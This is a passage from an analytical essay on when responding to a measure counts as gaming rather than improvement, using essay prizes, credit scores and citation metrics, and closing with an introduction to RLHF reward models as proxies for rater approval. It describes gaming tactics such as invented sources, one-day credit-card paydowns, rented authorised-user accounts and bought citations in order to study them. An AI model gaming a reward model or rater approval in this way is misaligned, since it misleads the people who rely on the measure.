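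rise in Y = rise in Y* + rise in (Y − Y*)

We can also replace the target in Miller and colleagues' formula with Y*. I(f) then measures how much the prize improves essays by the judges' own better-informed standards. Y* has a value even if nobody holds a second round of judging, but the organisers could estimate it by giving the judges a few of the essays again, with more time.

Suppose a prize goes to the essay with the highest mark, and the judges have an hour for each essay and no access to a library. Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a draft that would get 60 under any judging conditions. Ana notices that her argument depends on an undefended assumption, and adds two pages defending it. Ben reads what the judges have published, sees that they like short sentences and quotations from Montaigne, and revises his essay to include both. Cleo invents a letter in a distant archive that seems to prove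 her thesis, knowing that the judges have no time to check. All three essays now get 70.

Suppose that, with a week and a good library, the judges would give Ana 74, because they would see how much her new pages matter. They would still give Ben 70, because knowing Montaigne better wouldn't make them like him less. They would give Cleo 45. If we also told them how each entrant had prepared, they might decide that Ben had been trying to win their favor and lower his score back to 60. The table shows each entrant's score under each standard, with the change in the informed verdict in brackets.

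| Standard | Ana (argument) | Ben (tastes) | Cleo (invented letter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict itself | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| The rules of the prize | No breach | No breach | Gaming, if sources must be genuine |
| The purpose, if it is sound reasoning | Improvement | Gaming | Gaming |
| Informed verdict, with a week and a library | Improvement (+14) | Improvement (+10) | Gaming (−15) |
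| Informed verdict, with the entrants' methods also known | Improvement (+14) | Gaming (0) | Gaming (−15) |

Cleo scored ten extra marks because she lost 15 in the informed verdict but gained 25 from what the judges didn't know. If the rules don't cover sources, what she did may not count as gaming by the procedural standard, but it does by the informed verdict.

The purpose in the third row could have been different. If the sponsor were a magazine that wanted essays its readers would enjoy, and it had chosen judges whose tastes were similar to those readers' tastes, Ben would have done what the prize was for. Even this magazine would probably object to Cleo's letter, since it might have to print an apology.

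An informed verdict is still a verdict, so the organisers could make it the measure by giving the judges a week and a library. Y would then equal Y*, and the gap would close. Developers narrow the same kind of gap when they give human raters more time or better tools. Better conditions would stop Cleo, which is a good reason to provide them, but anything that still impressed the judges would again count as an improvement. Anyone who thinks Ben is gaming the better-run prize has to appeal to even better conditions or to the prize's purpose.

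### Who chooses the conditions?

Ben's case also shows how someone could rig the standard. A rival who wants to accuse him of gaming can insist that informed judges would know how he prepared, and a friend can leave that condition out.

The philosopher Crispin Wright faced a related problem when he tried to say which qualities depend on judgment. For colour, his conditions are that the object is in full view, in good light and not too far away, and that the observer is attentive and has normal eyesight. He requires such conditions to be substantial, which rules out "whatever it takes for the observer to be right", since that makes her right by definition. He also requires them to be independent, meaning that they don't presuppose any facts about the quality in question.

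Specifying that the judges have good taste would break the independence requirement, because we can't tell who has good taste without some idea of which essays are good. Wright found the same problem with moral judgment. A morally suitable person should judge whether a remark was culpably insensitive, but who is suitable is itself a moral question. He concluded that moral values differ from colours in this respect. Koons draws a related distinction between saying that an action is right if it would elicit a certain response and saying that it is right if it merits that response. If Y* is the mark that an essay merits, it is an independent standard of quality rather than a prediction about the judges, and a sponsor who wants that standard never had a constituted target.

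Wright's requirements don't settle Ben's case, since how he prepared is an ordinary fact that the judges could be given. The way the judges already correct themselves may be a better guide. Pettit suggests that people who use a word like "red" want to talk about a property they can all recognise, so when their impressions conflict they look for influences to discount. Coloured light is one, because ignoring what people see under it helps them to agree. Favourable conditions are the ones without such influences. If our judges have always withdrawn a mark when a source turned out to be fake, checking sources belongs in c*. If they have known for years that entrants study their tastes and have never changed a mark because of it, Ben's friend has the better case.

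This won't correct bad habits that all the judges share. If none of them has ever minded an invented source, their practice gives us no reason to include a check for one. But it does keep both the rival and the friend from choosing the conditions.

An entrant could also try to change the judges' tastes instead of improving the essay. Suppose Ben spends the year before the prize writing reviews that persuade the judges to love Montaigne. They will then prefer his essay, even with all the time and facts they want. On Wright's treatment of colour, tomatoes would still be red if everyone went colour-blind tomorrow, because what counts is how people actually see now. We could handle Ben's case the same way and define Y* by the judges' tastes when they announced the prize. But this definition would ignore anything the judges may have learned from Ben's reviews.

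### Letting the entrant adapt

Better conditions can change the thing we want to judge. The standard example is a chameleon sitting on a green cloth in the dark. We turn on the light to find out its colour, and the chameleon turns green. If we define its colour by how it would look in good light, we have to say that it was already green in the dark, even if it was red until the light came on.

Cleo would behave like the chameleon. If she had known the judges would have a library, she wouldn't have invented the letter, and they would have read a different essay. Wright deals with the chameleon by restricting his formula to cases where conditions really are good. As Hindriks notes, the restricted formula no longer determines what colour things are when conditions are not good. This would make it useless for detecting gaming, because we want to know about Cleo's essay precisely when the judges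 can't check it.

The solution is to keep the essay as she submitted it and change only the conditions of judging. In a causal model, we would intervene on how much time the judges have and which facts they know after the closing date, when these can no longer influence what she writes. This is easy for an essay but harder for a job interview. An interviewer who has read the applicant's file will ask different questions and get different answers, so there may be no single performance to judge under both conditions.

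### How much has to be specified

The last objection is that Y* may not have a value. If we say only that the judges are "better informed", their mark for an essay might depend on whether they read its critics before the essay (65) or after it (72). The judges might also never agree. Alfano, in *A Danger of Definition; Polar Predicates in Metaethics*, points out a similar consequence of one of Euthyphro's definitions. If the gods never all agree about any act, no act is pious or impious under that definition.

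Hindriks finds real cases of this kind in constitutional law. Johnston had suggested that an American law is constitutional if the Supreme Court isn't disposed to regard it as unconstitutional. Hindriks objects that a clear conflict with the constitution doesn't depend on the court's dispositions, and that in an unclear case there may be no fact about how the court would rule. The judges have to consider the relevant information, take due care and accept no bribes, but these conditions leave them some choice, and only the actual ruling settles the matter. An essay prize with two excellent entries is probably similar, so the runner-up can't claim that a proper, informed verdict would have gone her way.

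However, to say that someone has gamed a verdict, we don't need the exact value of Y*. We only need to know whether her response raised it. Let C be the set of better conditions that someone could reasonably propose, given what the organisers have said. If a response raises the actual verdict, we can then classify it as follows:

- It is clearly an improvement if it raises Y* under every condition in C.
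- It is clearly gaming if it raises Y* under none of them.
- Otherwise the case is unsettled.

For Cleo, we only have to specify that the judges can find out whether the letter exists. They might then give her 40, 45 or 55, depending on how long they have and how strict they feel, but the exact figure doesn't matter as long as every possible figure is below 60. We can't specify less than this, because if C included the actual conditions, under which nobody can check, her invention would raise the verdict under at least one member of C and so could never be clear gaming by this rule. Ana's case needs even less detail, because it is hard to think of any better conditions under which the judges would stop caring about a gap in the argument.

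Whether Ben gamed the prize depends on its purpose, and specifically on whether the judges' tastes are part of what it is meant to reward. If the organisers announced a prize for the essay that the judges most enjoy, he has improved his entry, but if they announced one for the best argument, he has gamed it. If they only said "the best essay", his rival and his friend can reasonably continue to disagree, and there may be no fact about which of them is right.

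## Credit scores, lending rules and default

"Creditworthy" is at least as vague as "the best essay". When a bank tells Dana that she is creditworthy, it may mean any of four things:

- Her credit score is high.
- The bank's current rules approve her.
- She will repay this loan on these terms.
- She is generally disposed to repay what she borrows.

A borrower's credit score is a constituted target because it is whatever a formula returns for her credit file, which is a credit bureau's record of her debts and payments. She has several scores because companies use different formulas. When Avery and colleagues wrote their 2010 Federal Reserve study, FICO's score counted accounts on which someone was only an authorised user, while VantageScore, a rival, ignored them. Neither company was wrong about its own score, since its formula defined that score, but either could still mispredict who would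 repay.

Approval is also defined by its own measure, the lender's decision. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) describes a new model at Affirm, which lends to shoppers at the checkout. The model approves people whom Affirm's earlier models would have declined, including some with no FICO score. These shoppers could go from being declined to being approved without doing anything.

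Repayment is an independent target because a borrower either repays or doesn't, however the score is defined. A disposition to repay, if it exists, is also independent. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, uses "creditworthiness" in roughly this sense, to mean the likelihood that someone will repay her debts, and treats the score as a signal of it. More than 32 million American adults have no conventional score because their credit reports contain too little information, and lenders generally presume that they are uncreditworthy. That presumption can be mistaken only if creditworthiness is something other than a score or an approval.

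Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that creditworthiness is an artifact of how the credit industry frames the problem. Suppose a farmer gets all his income at harvest and often misses monthly payments, but would reliably repay a loan that fell due every October. A salaried clerk never misses a monthly payment, but she spends whatever is left and could never produce a large sum in October. Which of them counts as creditworthy depends on whether lenders collect monthly or once a year.

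*Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, quotes an earlier work on how scoring systems "redefined creditworthiness as a function of abstract statistical risk".

Creditworthiness still differs from league points. The industry chooses what to measure, much as a health service chooses to count readmissions within thirty days, but the farmer's payments still determine the result. The argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a general disposition to repay. We can ask how often Dana would repay a specified range of loans, but unless we specify one, there may be no fact about whether she or the farmer is more creditworthy.

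### What counts as default

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) uses default as an example of a target that is harder to define than it seems. In a public dataset from the Federal Reserve, the default variable covers anyone who, during the period, was at least 90 days late on one or more accounts or acquired a public record item (such as a bankruptcy) or a new account with a collection agency. Dana could therefore repay her car loan in full and still count as a defaulter because of an old phone bill. Hardt and Recht warn that more data won't fix a poor target variable, since the model only gets better at predicting the flawed version.

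Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, says the FICO score it sells indicates how likely someone is to become more than 90 days delinquent in the next 24 months. The model that Avery and colleagues used had the same 90-day threshold but an 18-month window. A borrower counted as "bad" if any account was 90 days late, and "good" if at least one account was in order and none was bad or doubtful. The model's builders left out borrowers who were neither, such as someone 45 days late, when they fitted it.

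These thresholds are conventions, but the records can still be wrong about what happened, for example if a bank loses a payment. So default passes the error test for an independent target. But one part of it is constituted by agreement. A payment is late only relative to a due date, which the lender and borrower can agree to change. If Dana is 80 days late and the bank gives her another two months, she stops being late without paying anything.

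*Managers versus Machines* (2022), a study of commercial lending, notes that each institution sets its own definition of default. The large loan portfolio it studied had only 359 defaults, a rate below 1%, partly because commercial lenders often renegotiate. Renegotiation may be sensible, since a business with more time may eventually pay. But a loan officer whose bonus depends on a low default rate could also extend every doubtful loan until after the bonus arrives, which would lower the recorded rate without bringing in any more money.

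### Paying down a card for a day

Suppose Dana owes 4,500 on a credit card with a limit of 5,000. The day before the card company sends its monthly report of her balance to the credit bureaus, she pays off 4,000 from her savings. After the report, she borrows the 4,000 back. Her reported utilisation, the share of her limit she is using, falls from 90% to 10%. Apart from a day or two of interest, her debts and savings end up where they started.

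Higher utilisation tends to lower scores. FICO cited higher utilisation and more missed payments as reasons the average American score fell by two points to 715 in 2025. Suppose Dana's score rises from 640 to 690, and her bank approves anyone with at least 660.

| Meaning of "creditworthy" | Kind of target | Effect of the payment | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score | Constituted | 640 becomes 690 | Improvement |
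| Approval under the bank's current rules | Constituted | "No" becomes "yes" | Improvement |
| Repayment of this loan on these terms | Independent | None | Gaming |
| Disposition to repay a stated range of loans | Independent | None | Gaming |

She hasn't gamed the procedure, because she really did owe 500 on the day the company reported. Her payment does count as gaming when judged against an informed verdict. A bank that could see her daily balance and her savings would make the same decision whether or not she moved the 4,000, so the payment raises only the actual verdict.

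However, an informed bank might well approve her. Someone who owes 4,500 is a safer borrower with 4,000 in savings than with none. The payment didn't make Dana any safer, but a score of 690 may describe her better than 640 did. If she had no savings and borrowed the 4,000 from her brother for two days, 640 would probably be more accurate, though her credit file would look the same.

A longer record would reveal some of this. According to Equifax's *The Most Predictive FICO Scores Ever*, the newer FICO Score 10T uses 24 months of balances and payments, so one month at 10% would stand out among 23 months at 90%. But if Dana repeats the manoeuvre every month, and her file contains only one balance per month, she will look like someone who puts 4,000 of shopping on her card and pays it off on time.

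### When the interest rate causes the default

A score can also affect whether the borrower repays. Suppose a bank lends 10,000 for a year, which the borrower repays in one sum with interest. People with high scores pay 8% and owe 10,800 at the end, while people with low scores pay 20% and owe 12,000. Now take 1,000 borrowers with low scores:

- 50 won't be able to find even 10,800.
- 100 could find 10,800 but not 12,000.
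- 850 could find 12,000.

A bank predicts that 15% of 1,000 borrowers with low credit scores will default and charges them 20% interest, and 150 default, as predicted. If a different formula had given the same people high scores, the bank would have predicted that 5% would default and charged them 8%, and 50 would have defaulted, so that prediction would have been correct too.

The score has helped to cause some of the defaults, but it hasn't defined these people as defaulters. For 900 of the borrowers, the rate makes no difference to whether they repay. The other 100 default a year later, when they can't pay the last 1,200. The bank could also separate the score from its effect by charging 8% to 500 randomly chosen low scorers. About 25 of them would default, compared with about 75 of the 500 who still paid 20%.

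The trial could benefit the bank. If defaulters pay back nothing, the bank makes 850 × 2,000 − 150 × 10,000 = 200,000 by charging everyone 20%, and 950 × 800 − 50 × 10,000 = 260,000 by charging everyone 8%. But without a trial, it only has records of low scorers who were charged 20%, and every year those records confirm that 15% of them default.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Demos, an American policy research group, points out that Black and Latino borrowers are more likely to have low scores and to be offered expensive loans, which "may contribute to more defaults". This describes the mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of its effect.

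Repayment is still a separate outcome, so the causal test applies, but its result can depend on which loan the target refers to. Suppose Dana is one of the 1,000, and we don't know which group she belongs to. By paying down her card for a day, she gets a high score and an 8% loan, and her chance of defaulting falls from 15% to 5%. Paying down the card was an improvement if the target is repayment of whatever loan she gets, but it was gaming if the target is repayment of a loan at 20%, because at that rate she is as likely to default as before. A bank needs the first target to forecast its losses and the second to find out whether Dana has become a safer borrower. The third meaning of creditworthiness therefore has to include the terms of the loan.

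When a lender refuses someone a loan, nobody sees whether that person would have repaid it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy American mortgages from lenders, have generally required a score of at least 620 on FICO's older formula, so their historical data contain almost no loans to people below that line.

The gap in the data also distorts comparisons between scores. FICO compared how well its newer and older scores separated defaulters from other borrowers. The newer score was 9.7% better in an ordinary sample of approved mortgages, and 18.8% better when FICO reweighted the sample to resemble the Fannie Mae data. FICO attributes the difference to the older score having already been used to screen out the riskiest applicants, so the comparison didn't count its success in identifying them. FICO has a commercial interest in this explanation, because it was arguing that the same effect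 makes its competitor VantageScore look better, but the reasoning seems sound.

### Renting a stranger's good record

Anyone with a willing relative can become an authorised user on an old, well-kept card. In 2007, companies began selling the same advantage to people without such a relative. The customer pays a fee, and the company finds a stranger who will add her to his account in return for part of the fee. She is an authorised user in name only, since she gets neither a card nor the account number.

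Avery and colleagues estimated how much this could raise scores. They took 232,467 credit records and added to each an imaginary account that was sixteen years old, with a limit of $15,000, a balance of $1 and no late payments. The scores ran from 0 to 100, according to a person's rank in the population. The average score rose by 6.9 points overall and by 22.4 points among people whose oldest account was less than two years old. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up a category. Avery and colleagues concluded that the practice may give people more access to credit without improving their "true creditworthiness", by which they must mean something other than a score or an approval.

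Large lenders told Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, that these services "artificially inflate" applicants' scores, according to American Banker. On 5 June 2007, Fair Isaac said that the next version of the score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts (Inman, 2007).

The following year, FICO's *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts* announced that FICO 08 would count the accounts after all, but with a new method for reducing the effect of tampering. FICO gave the federal rule about spouses' accounts as its legal reason, and estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users. It called the method patent-pending and didn't explain how the method distinguished a spouse from a paying stranger. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reported that an authorised-user account could add as much as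 400 points under older versions of the score, but would add much less under the new one.

Another reason to keep the accounts was that they helped slightly in predicting who would pay. A young woman on her mother's card, for example, may have learned her habits from her mother or be able to turn to her for help. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without the accounts, its overall score on a standard measure of how well it separates good borrowers from bad fell from 57.1 to 57.0. The drop was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories, who also have the most to gain by renting an account.

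Rented accounts don't help everyone. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sued RCA Credit Services for claiming that piggybacking would invariably lift customers' scores into the 700s. Duque-Ribeiro writes in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that a FICO scientist testified for the agency. The scientist's simulations showed that adding good accounts to a low-scoring file rarely raised the score that far in a short time. FICO has an interest in showing that its score is hard to game, but the Federal Reserve study is consistent with his results. Among subprime borrowers with very few accounts, 46.8% moved up a category, compared with 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies. RCA lost on every count, but the case concerned its claims to its own customers and didn't settle whether those customers had wronged any lender.

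It is hard to say that they broke the scoring procedure, since the stranger did add the customer to his account and the card company truthfully reported that he had. The arrangement more clearly goes against the purpose of the rule, because a customer who never receives the card has contributed nothing to the account's history. According to Avery and colleagues, the Federal Reserve made lenders consider spouses' accounts partly because a spouse who used an account had often done as much as its legal holder to keep up the payments.

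### Rent and buy now, pay later

Score makers also change what goes into a credit file. For example, FICO's newer score includes rental data. Suppose Eli has paid his rent on time for ten years and asks his landlord to start reporting it. His score goes up, but he is no more likely to repay a loan than before. By the causal test, if repayment is the target, Eli has gamed the score as much as someone who rents a stranger's account.

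Hardly anyone would accuse him of gaming, because his report makes the lender's estimate more accurate. Suppose his true chance of default is 5%, and the rent record lowers the lender's estimate from 12% to 7%. The lender's error shrinks from seven percentage points to two. If a rented account causes the same drop in the estimate for a customer whose true chance is 15%, the error grows from three points to eight. The causal test doesn't distinguish between these two people, because its result depends only on whether their chance of repaying has changed.

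When rent reporting is voluntary, though, tenants who pay late are unlikely to ask their landlords to report their payments. Lenders may then start to treat a missing rent record as a bad sign, even when the landlord just didn't bother to report.

Buy-now-pay-later loans let shoppers spread the cost of a purchase, often over four payments in six weeks. Morga (2026), in *Americans are using buy now, pay later more than ever*, reports that Americans spent more than $160 billion through them in the previous year. These loans didn't affect credit scores in the past. Now Affirm and Klarna report to two of the three big credit bureaus, Experian and TransUnion, while Afterpay reports to none. A credit card expert told Morga that taking out a plan doesn't affect a borrower's credit for now, but that missing a payment can.

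A shopper who expects to miss a payment therefore has a reason to choose Afterpay over Klarna. Her score will stay higher than it would have with Klarna, although she is no more likely to pay. Her choice also hides the default from anyone who later uses credit files to check how accurate the score was. If she falls 90 days behind with Afterpay but keeps up with her other debts, she will count as a good borrower and the prediction that she would pay will count as correct, unless the debt reaches a collection agency that reports it.

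## Citation counts and research impact

A researcher can influence others even if none of them cite her. A biologist may borrow a method from a colleague's talk, or drop an experiment because a colleague's paper convinced him it would fail, without citing the colleague in either case. Universities can't easily see this kind of influence, so many of them look at citation figures instead. People call both things "impact", but influence on other researchers is an independent target, while a citation figure is a constituted one, because a formula defines it.

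### The h-index and the impact factor

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005). A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of her papers have at least h citations each. Suppose Farah has five papers, with 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations. Four of them have at least four citations, but only three have at least five, so her h-index is 4.

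Hirsch wanted to quantify the "cumulative impact and relevance" of a person's research, so he was using the h-index, which is defined by how it is calculated, to estimate something independent of it. *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* reports that the h-index correlates with other researchers' evaluations of impact and quality, which nobody would have needed to check if impact were just the h-index.

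The equivalent figure for journals is the impact factor. The company Clarivate calculates it every year from the Web of Science, its database of papers and their references. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the formula for the latest edition:

impact factor = C / N

C is the number of times that publications from 2025 cite anything the journal published in 2023 or 2024. N is the number of articles and reviews the journal published in those two years. Editorials and letters can add to C but not to N. A journal with 200 articles and 600 citations has an impact factor of 3.0. If it also publishes ten editorials that together receive 60 citations, its impact factor rises to 3.3.

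In 2025 Clarivate stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn, usually because of errors or fraud. Retraction Watch (2025), a blog that tracks retractions, reported that this changed the figures for 1% of journals, although people had not read or used their papers any less.

An impact factor can still be wrong by its own rules. Authors abbreviate and misspell journal titles, so Clarivate keeps a dictionary of variants. If the dictionary is missing a variant, the journal's impact factor will be too low, and Clarivate can correct it later in the year.

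### Where three more citations come from

Suppose Farah's fourth paper gains one citation and her fifth gains two. Her papers now have 10, 8, 5, 5 and 5 citations, so her h-index has risen from 4 to 5. That is a 25% increase, while her total citations have risen by 10%, from 30 to 33. If all three citations had gone to her first paper, her h-index would have stayed at 4, even with another thousand. Knowing the formula is therefore an advantage. Getting from 5 to 6 is harder, because she would need a sixth paper and at least nine more citations.

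Two new papers can supply the three citations if one cites both of Farah's papers that need them and the other cites only the fifth. Their author might be a reader who used her methods, Farah herself, or a member of a citation ring she has paid. (A citation ring is a group of researchers who arrange to cite one another or, sometimes, paying customers.) Her h-index is 5 in every case, so a university that wants high h-indexes for their own sake has no reason to prefer one source to another.

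A university that wants influence does have a reason to distinguish between these citations. The reader's citations record influence that has already happened. Farah's citations of her own work may be proper, since people build on their earlier work, but they don't show that she has influenced anyone else. The ring's citations show only that she paid for them. By the causal test, paying the ring is gaming unless the higher count attracts readers who go on to use her work. In that case the count would be partly self-fulfilling, because it would have helped produce some real influence.

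Farah could also write to someone who used her fifth paper without citing it and ask him to cite it in his next article. Like Eli's rent record, the extra citation is gaming by the causal test, but it makes her citation count more accurate.

### Paying a debt or persuading a reader

To call a citation false, we need to know what it was supposed to convey. Banks that submitted figures for LIBOR were answering a written question, but an author who adds a reference is not, and sociologists have disagreed about what she is doing.

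Robert K. Merton saw citing a work as acknowledging an intellectual debt. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them and receive recognition in return, some of it through references from authors who use their work. If most authors cite for this reason, a paper with 300 citations has probably helped more people than a paper with three. The count still misses some influence because, as Merton pointed out, the most successful ideas become so familiar that people stop citing their source. For example, few physicists who write E = mc² cite Einstein's 1905 paper.

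Nigel Gilbert gave a different account in *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977). An author has to convince readers that her results are sound and important, so she cites papers they already respect. She may have learned more from an obscure thesis she never mentions than from the famous paper in her first sentence. On this view, a paper's 300 citations show that many authors expected their readers to respect it, which is evidence of its reputation but not necessarily of what anyone learned from it.

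The two theories disagree about which citations are false. Suppose a doctoral student has barely read Farah's work, but cites it because he expects her to review his paper. On Merton's view, he has acknowledged a debt he doesn't owe, while on Gilbert's, he has done what authors normally do, with one particular reader in mind. Clarivate's guide matches Merton's view, since it calls each reference "an acknowledgement of influence". If that is what a reference means, the student's citation is a false input, much like a bank's dishonest submission to LIBOR.

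### Fifty citations for an invented author

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, tested whether anyone could buy citations. They used a language model to write 20 articles under the name of an invented scientist and set up a profile on Google Scholar, a free search engine that also counts citations. They then approached a company that had supplied citations to a real researcher, and within weeks it sold them 50 citations for a fairly small fee.

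They chose Google Scholar because academics rely on it. In their survey of staff at the world's ten highest-ranked universities, most said they considered citations when evaluating candidates for jobs or promotion, and over 60% of those took the figures mainly from Google Scholar.

Ibrahim and colleagues also compared five real researchers who had suspicious profiles with others of similar age, field and output. In the year when the five researchers' citations peaked, 96% of those citations were missing from Scopus, a more selective database, compared with 43% for the comparison group. The ten papers that most often cited one of the five all cited the same 45 of that researcher's papers. In 18 of the 50 citing papers examined for the suspicious group, the references to the researcher appeared only in the bibliography. These references hardly seem to acknowledge a debt, and they can't have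 persuaded many readers, so they look false on both theories.

The purchase proves that citations are for sale, but it doesn't show that many people buy them. Nor do the five researchers, because Ibrahim and colleagues picked them for their odd records. To search more widely, they devised the c²-index, the largest number n for which n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. The five score between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates also score above 40, but only a small share of their citations arrive in bulk. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore multiply each researcher's index by the share of their citations that arrive in bulk. In a database of more than 200 million papers, 485 scientists have an adjusted score of at least 5, and no Nobel laureate scores above 2.

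Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove misconduct. A researcher who buys citations can also have a low score. If every paper that cites Farah does so only once, her c²-index is 1, however many of those citations she has bought. A seller who knew about the index could keep customers' scores low by spreading each customer's citations over more papers.

Researchers can also inflate their citation counts without buying citations. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (Delgado López-Cózar, 2012) describes how he and his colleagues put fake documents, attributed to a non-existent researcher, on a university website, with references to everything their group had published. Google Scholar picked up the documents about a month later. Delgado López-Cózar's citation count rose from 862 to 1,297, and the counts of the group's youngest members increased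 sixfold.

### Fake papers that cite each other

Paper mills are companies that fabricate research papers and sell them to people who want to be listed as authors. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* notes that mills often cite their own products. A Chinese news report, *Paper-mill fakes are cited twice as often as genuine papers* (Xu, 2026), describes a study in which the statistician Adrian Barnett and his colleagues tried to measure the effect.

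Barnett's team used a language model that had learned to recognise features of retracted paper-mill articles to screen 33,159 papers published from 2012 to 2023 in 20 high-impact journals on molecular cancer research. It flagged 4,085 papers (12.3%). The flagged papers had up to twice as many citations as the others and tended to cite other flagged papers. The team estimated that paper-mill articles may have raised one journal's two-year citation rate, a measure similar to the impact factor, by 10% to 21% a year. Barnett attributes the extra citations to mills including them in what they sell to customers.

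The model also flags some genuine papers. Adam Day, who founded the academic data company Clear Skies, told Xu it was unclear how much this had affected the results. Barnett replied that the sample was large enough for the overall pattern to hold. A large sample averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. If the model tends to flag genuine papers from a busy area of cancer research where everyone writes in the same style, those papers would cite each other, and collect many citations, for ordinary reasons.

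Researchers can also trade citations without a mill. In *Uncovering a “citation ring”*, Fisch (2026) reports on a ring that Retraction Watch claims to have found, and says such groups can "artificially inflate the impact of their work". The added citations are real, so "artificially" makes sense only if the count is supposed to measure something other than citations.

### Clarivate's exclusions

Clarivate withholds a journal's impact factor for a year if its citation pattern is well outside the normal range for its subject, for example because too many citations come from the journal itself. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists *Media Education*, which supplied 92% of the citations behind its own impact factor.

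The other pattern is citation stacking, in which one journal cites another unusually often and concentrates on papers from the two years the formula covers. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations behind the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of its citations to that journal were to papers from those two years.

Clarivate suppressed 33 impact factors in 2020, three in 2022, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. *Nandita Quaderi on reforming research assessment*, Zhang's (2026) interview with the editor-in-chief of the Web of Science, gives a total of eight for 2026. That is a tiny fraction of the 22,643 journals in Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026). The fall since 2025 might mean that fewer journals are manipulating their citations, or that more of them have learned how much they can do so without being suppressed.

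Clarivate can also remove a journal from the Web of Science, usually over the quality of what it publishes. Quaderi told Zhang that 85% of the journals Clarivate formally re-evaluates are removed.

The rule about retracted papers doesn't change most journals' impact factors, but it can lower a small journal's. In Clarivate's example, a journal with ten articles loses two of its ten citations, so its impact factor drops from 1.0 to 0.8. A journal that loses four of its 4,810 citations stays at 4.7. Retracted articles still count in the denominator.

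Clarivate publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers, which feeds into a well-known ranking of universities. The 2026 list has 6,802 names. Clarivate's analysts draw up a longlist from citation data and then remove people whose records worry them. According to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026), the warning signs include extreme self-citation, several new papers a week over long periods, and more than half of a person's citations coming from co-authors.

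Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list* reports that the company excluded about 300 people in 2021 and 2,045, or 23% of the candidates, in 2024. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* gives a figure of 2,400 for 2025. Clarivate had dropped mathematics from the list for two years because mathematicians cite so few papers that a small group of colleagues can crowd out everyone else. It now screens the field's most cited papers in advance.

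### Honest inputs or a new formula?

When Clarivate stopped counting citations from retracted papers, it replaced one defining measure with another. Under the old formula, a citation from a paper-mill article raised a journal's impact factor as much as any other citation, and the resulting figure was correct by definition. The reason to change the formula therefore had to come from outside it, and Clarivate ends its account of its researcher list by saying that "genuine impact and influence are what truly matter".

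Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), a page of answers to common questions, explains that the company keeps the thresholds for its list secret partly because publishing them might encourage "artificial attainment" of the status. If being a Highly Cited Researcher only meant meeting Clarivate's criteria, nobody could attain the status artificially.

Clarivate could reply that it has only been correcting the inputs to its formula. A cricket official who removes twenty runs that a bribed scorer invented hasn't changed the scoring rule. Likewise, if the formula was always meant to count acknowledgements of influence, a sold reference was never a proper input, and removing it restores the correct figure. This describes well how an index should treat the 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought, and it also fits the corrections for misspelled titles.

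It doesn't fit the suppression of journals so well, because Clarivate doesn't check whether references were made in good faith. The company told Retraction Watch (2024) that it doesn't presume a motive or accuse the journals of wrongdoing. A small field might have only one journal, whose authors cite it constantly because everything they need is in it. That journal could lose its impact factor even if every reference in it were made in good faith.

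An odd pattern may be the best available evidence of false inputs, since motives are so hard to establish. That would also explain why Clarivate withholds an impact factor instead of recalculating it, as it can't tell which references to remove. But *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* also lost its own impact factor, which its citations to the other journal can't have raised, so withholding that one looks more like a deterrent than a correction.

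Citations to retracted papers are an even harder case for the reply. A fraudulent paper may mislead hundreds of researchers before its journal retracts it, and those who cite it are truthfully acknowledging a harmful influence. Excluding their citations makes the measure a less complete record of influence but a better record of useful influence, which is presumably what Clarivate wants.

Clarivate says that a researcher who gets most of her citations from co-authors has "narrow influence", and that it is looking for people with broad influence. This rule isn't about honesty either, since her co-authors may have really relied on all the work they cite. She doesn't fit the purpose of the list, which Clarivate has now written into its criteria.

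Which explanation is right matters to Farah. Suppose her university promotes her for reaching an h-index of 5, and the index operator then discounts the ring's three citations. If they were false inputs, her h-index should have been 4 all along, and the university can say she misled it. Suppose instead that the three citations were her own and sincere, and the operator then stopped counting self-citations. Her h-index would also drop to 4, but it really was 5 when the university promoted her.

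## Reward models whose target is rater approval

Farah's university can look up her h-index in seconds, but a company that wants its AI system to give answers people approve of can't measure approval that quickly. Each rating takes up somebody's time, and training can involve millions of answers, so the company collects ratings for a small share of them and fits a model to predict the rest. The model's score for an answer can then differ from the rating that defines the target, just as the scholarship forecast can differ from the final average.

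### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and train it on example answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe what usually happens next:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In one dataset, someone asked who the South African president was. The rater preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that this might have changed to one that just said "Jacob Zuma".
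2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It is often a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r for each answer.
3. They train the original language model, now called the policy, to give answers with a high r.

Raters compare answers because people find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

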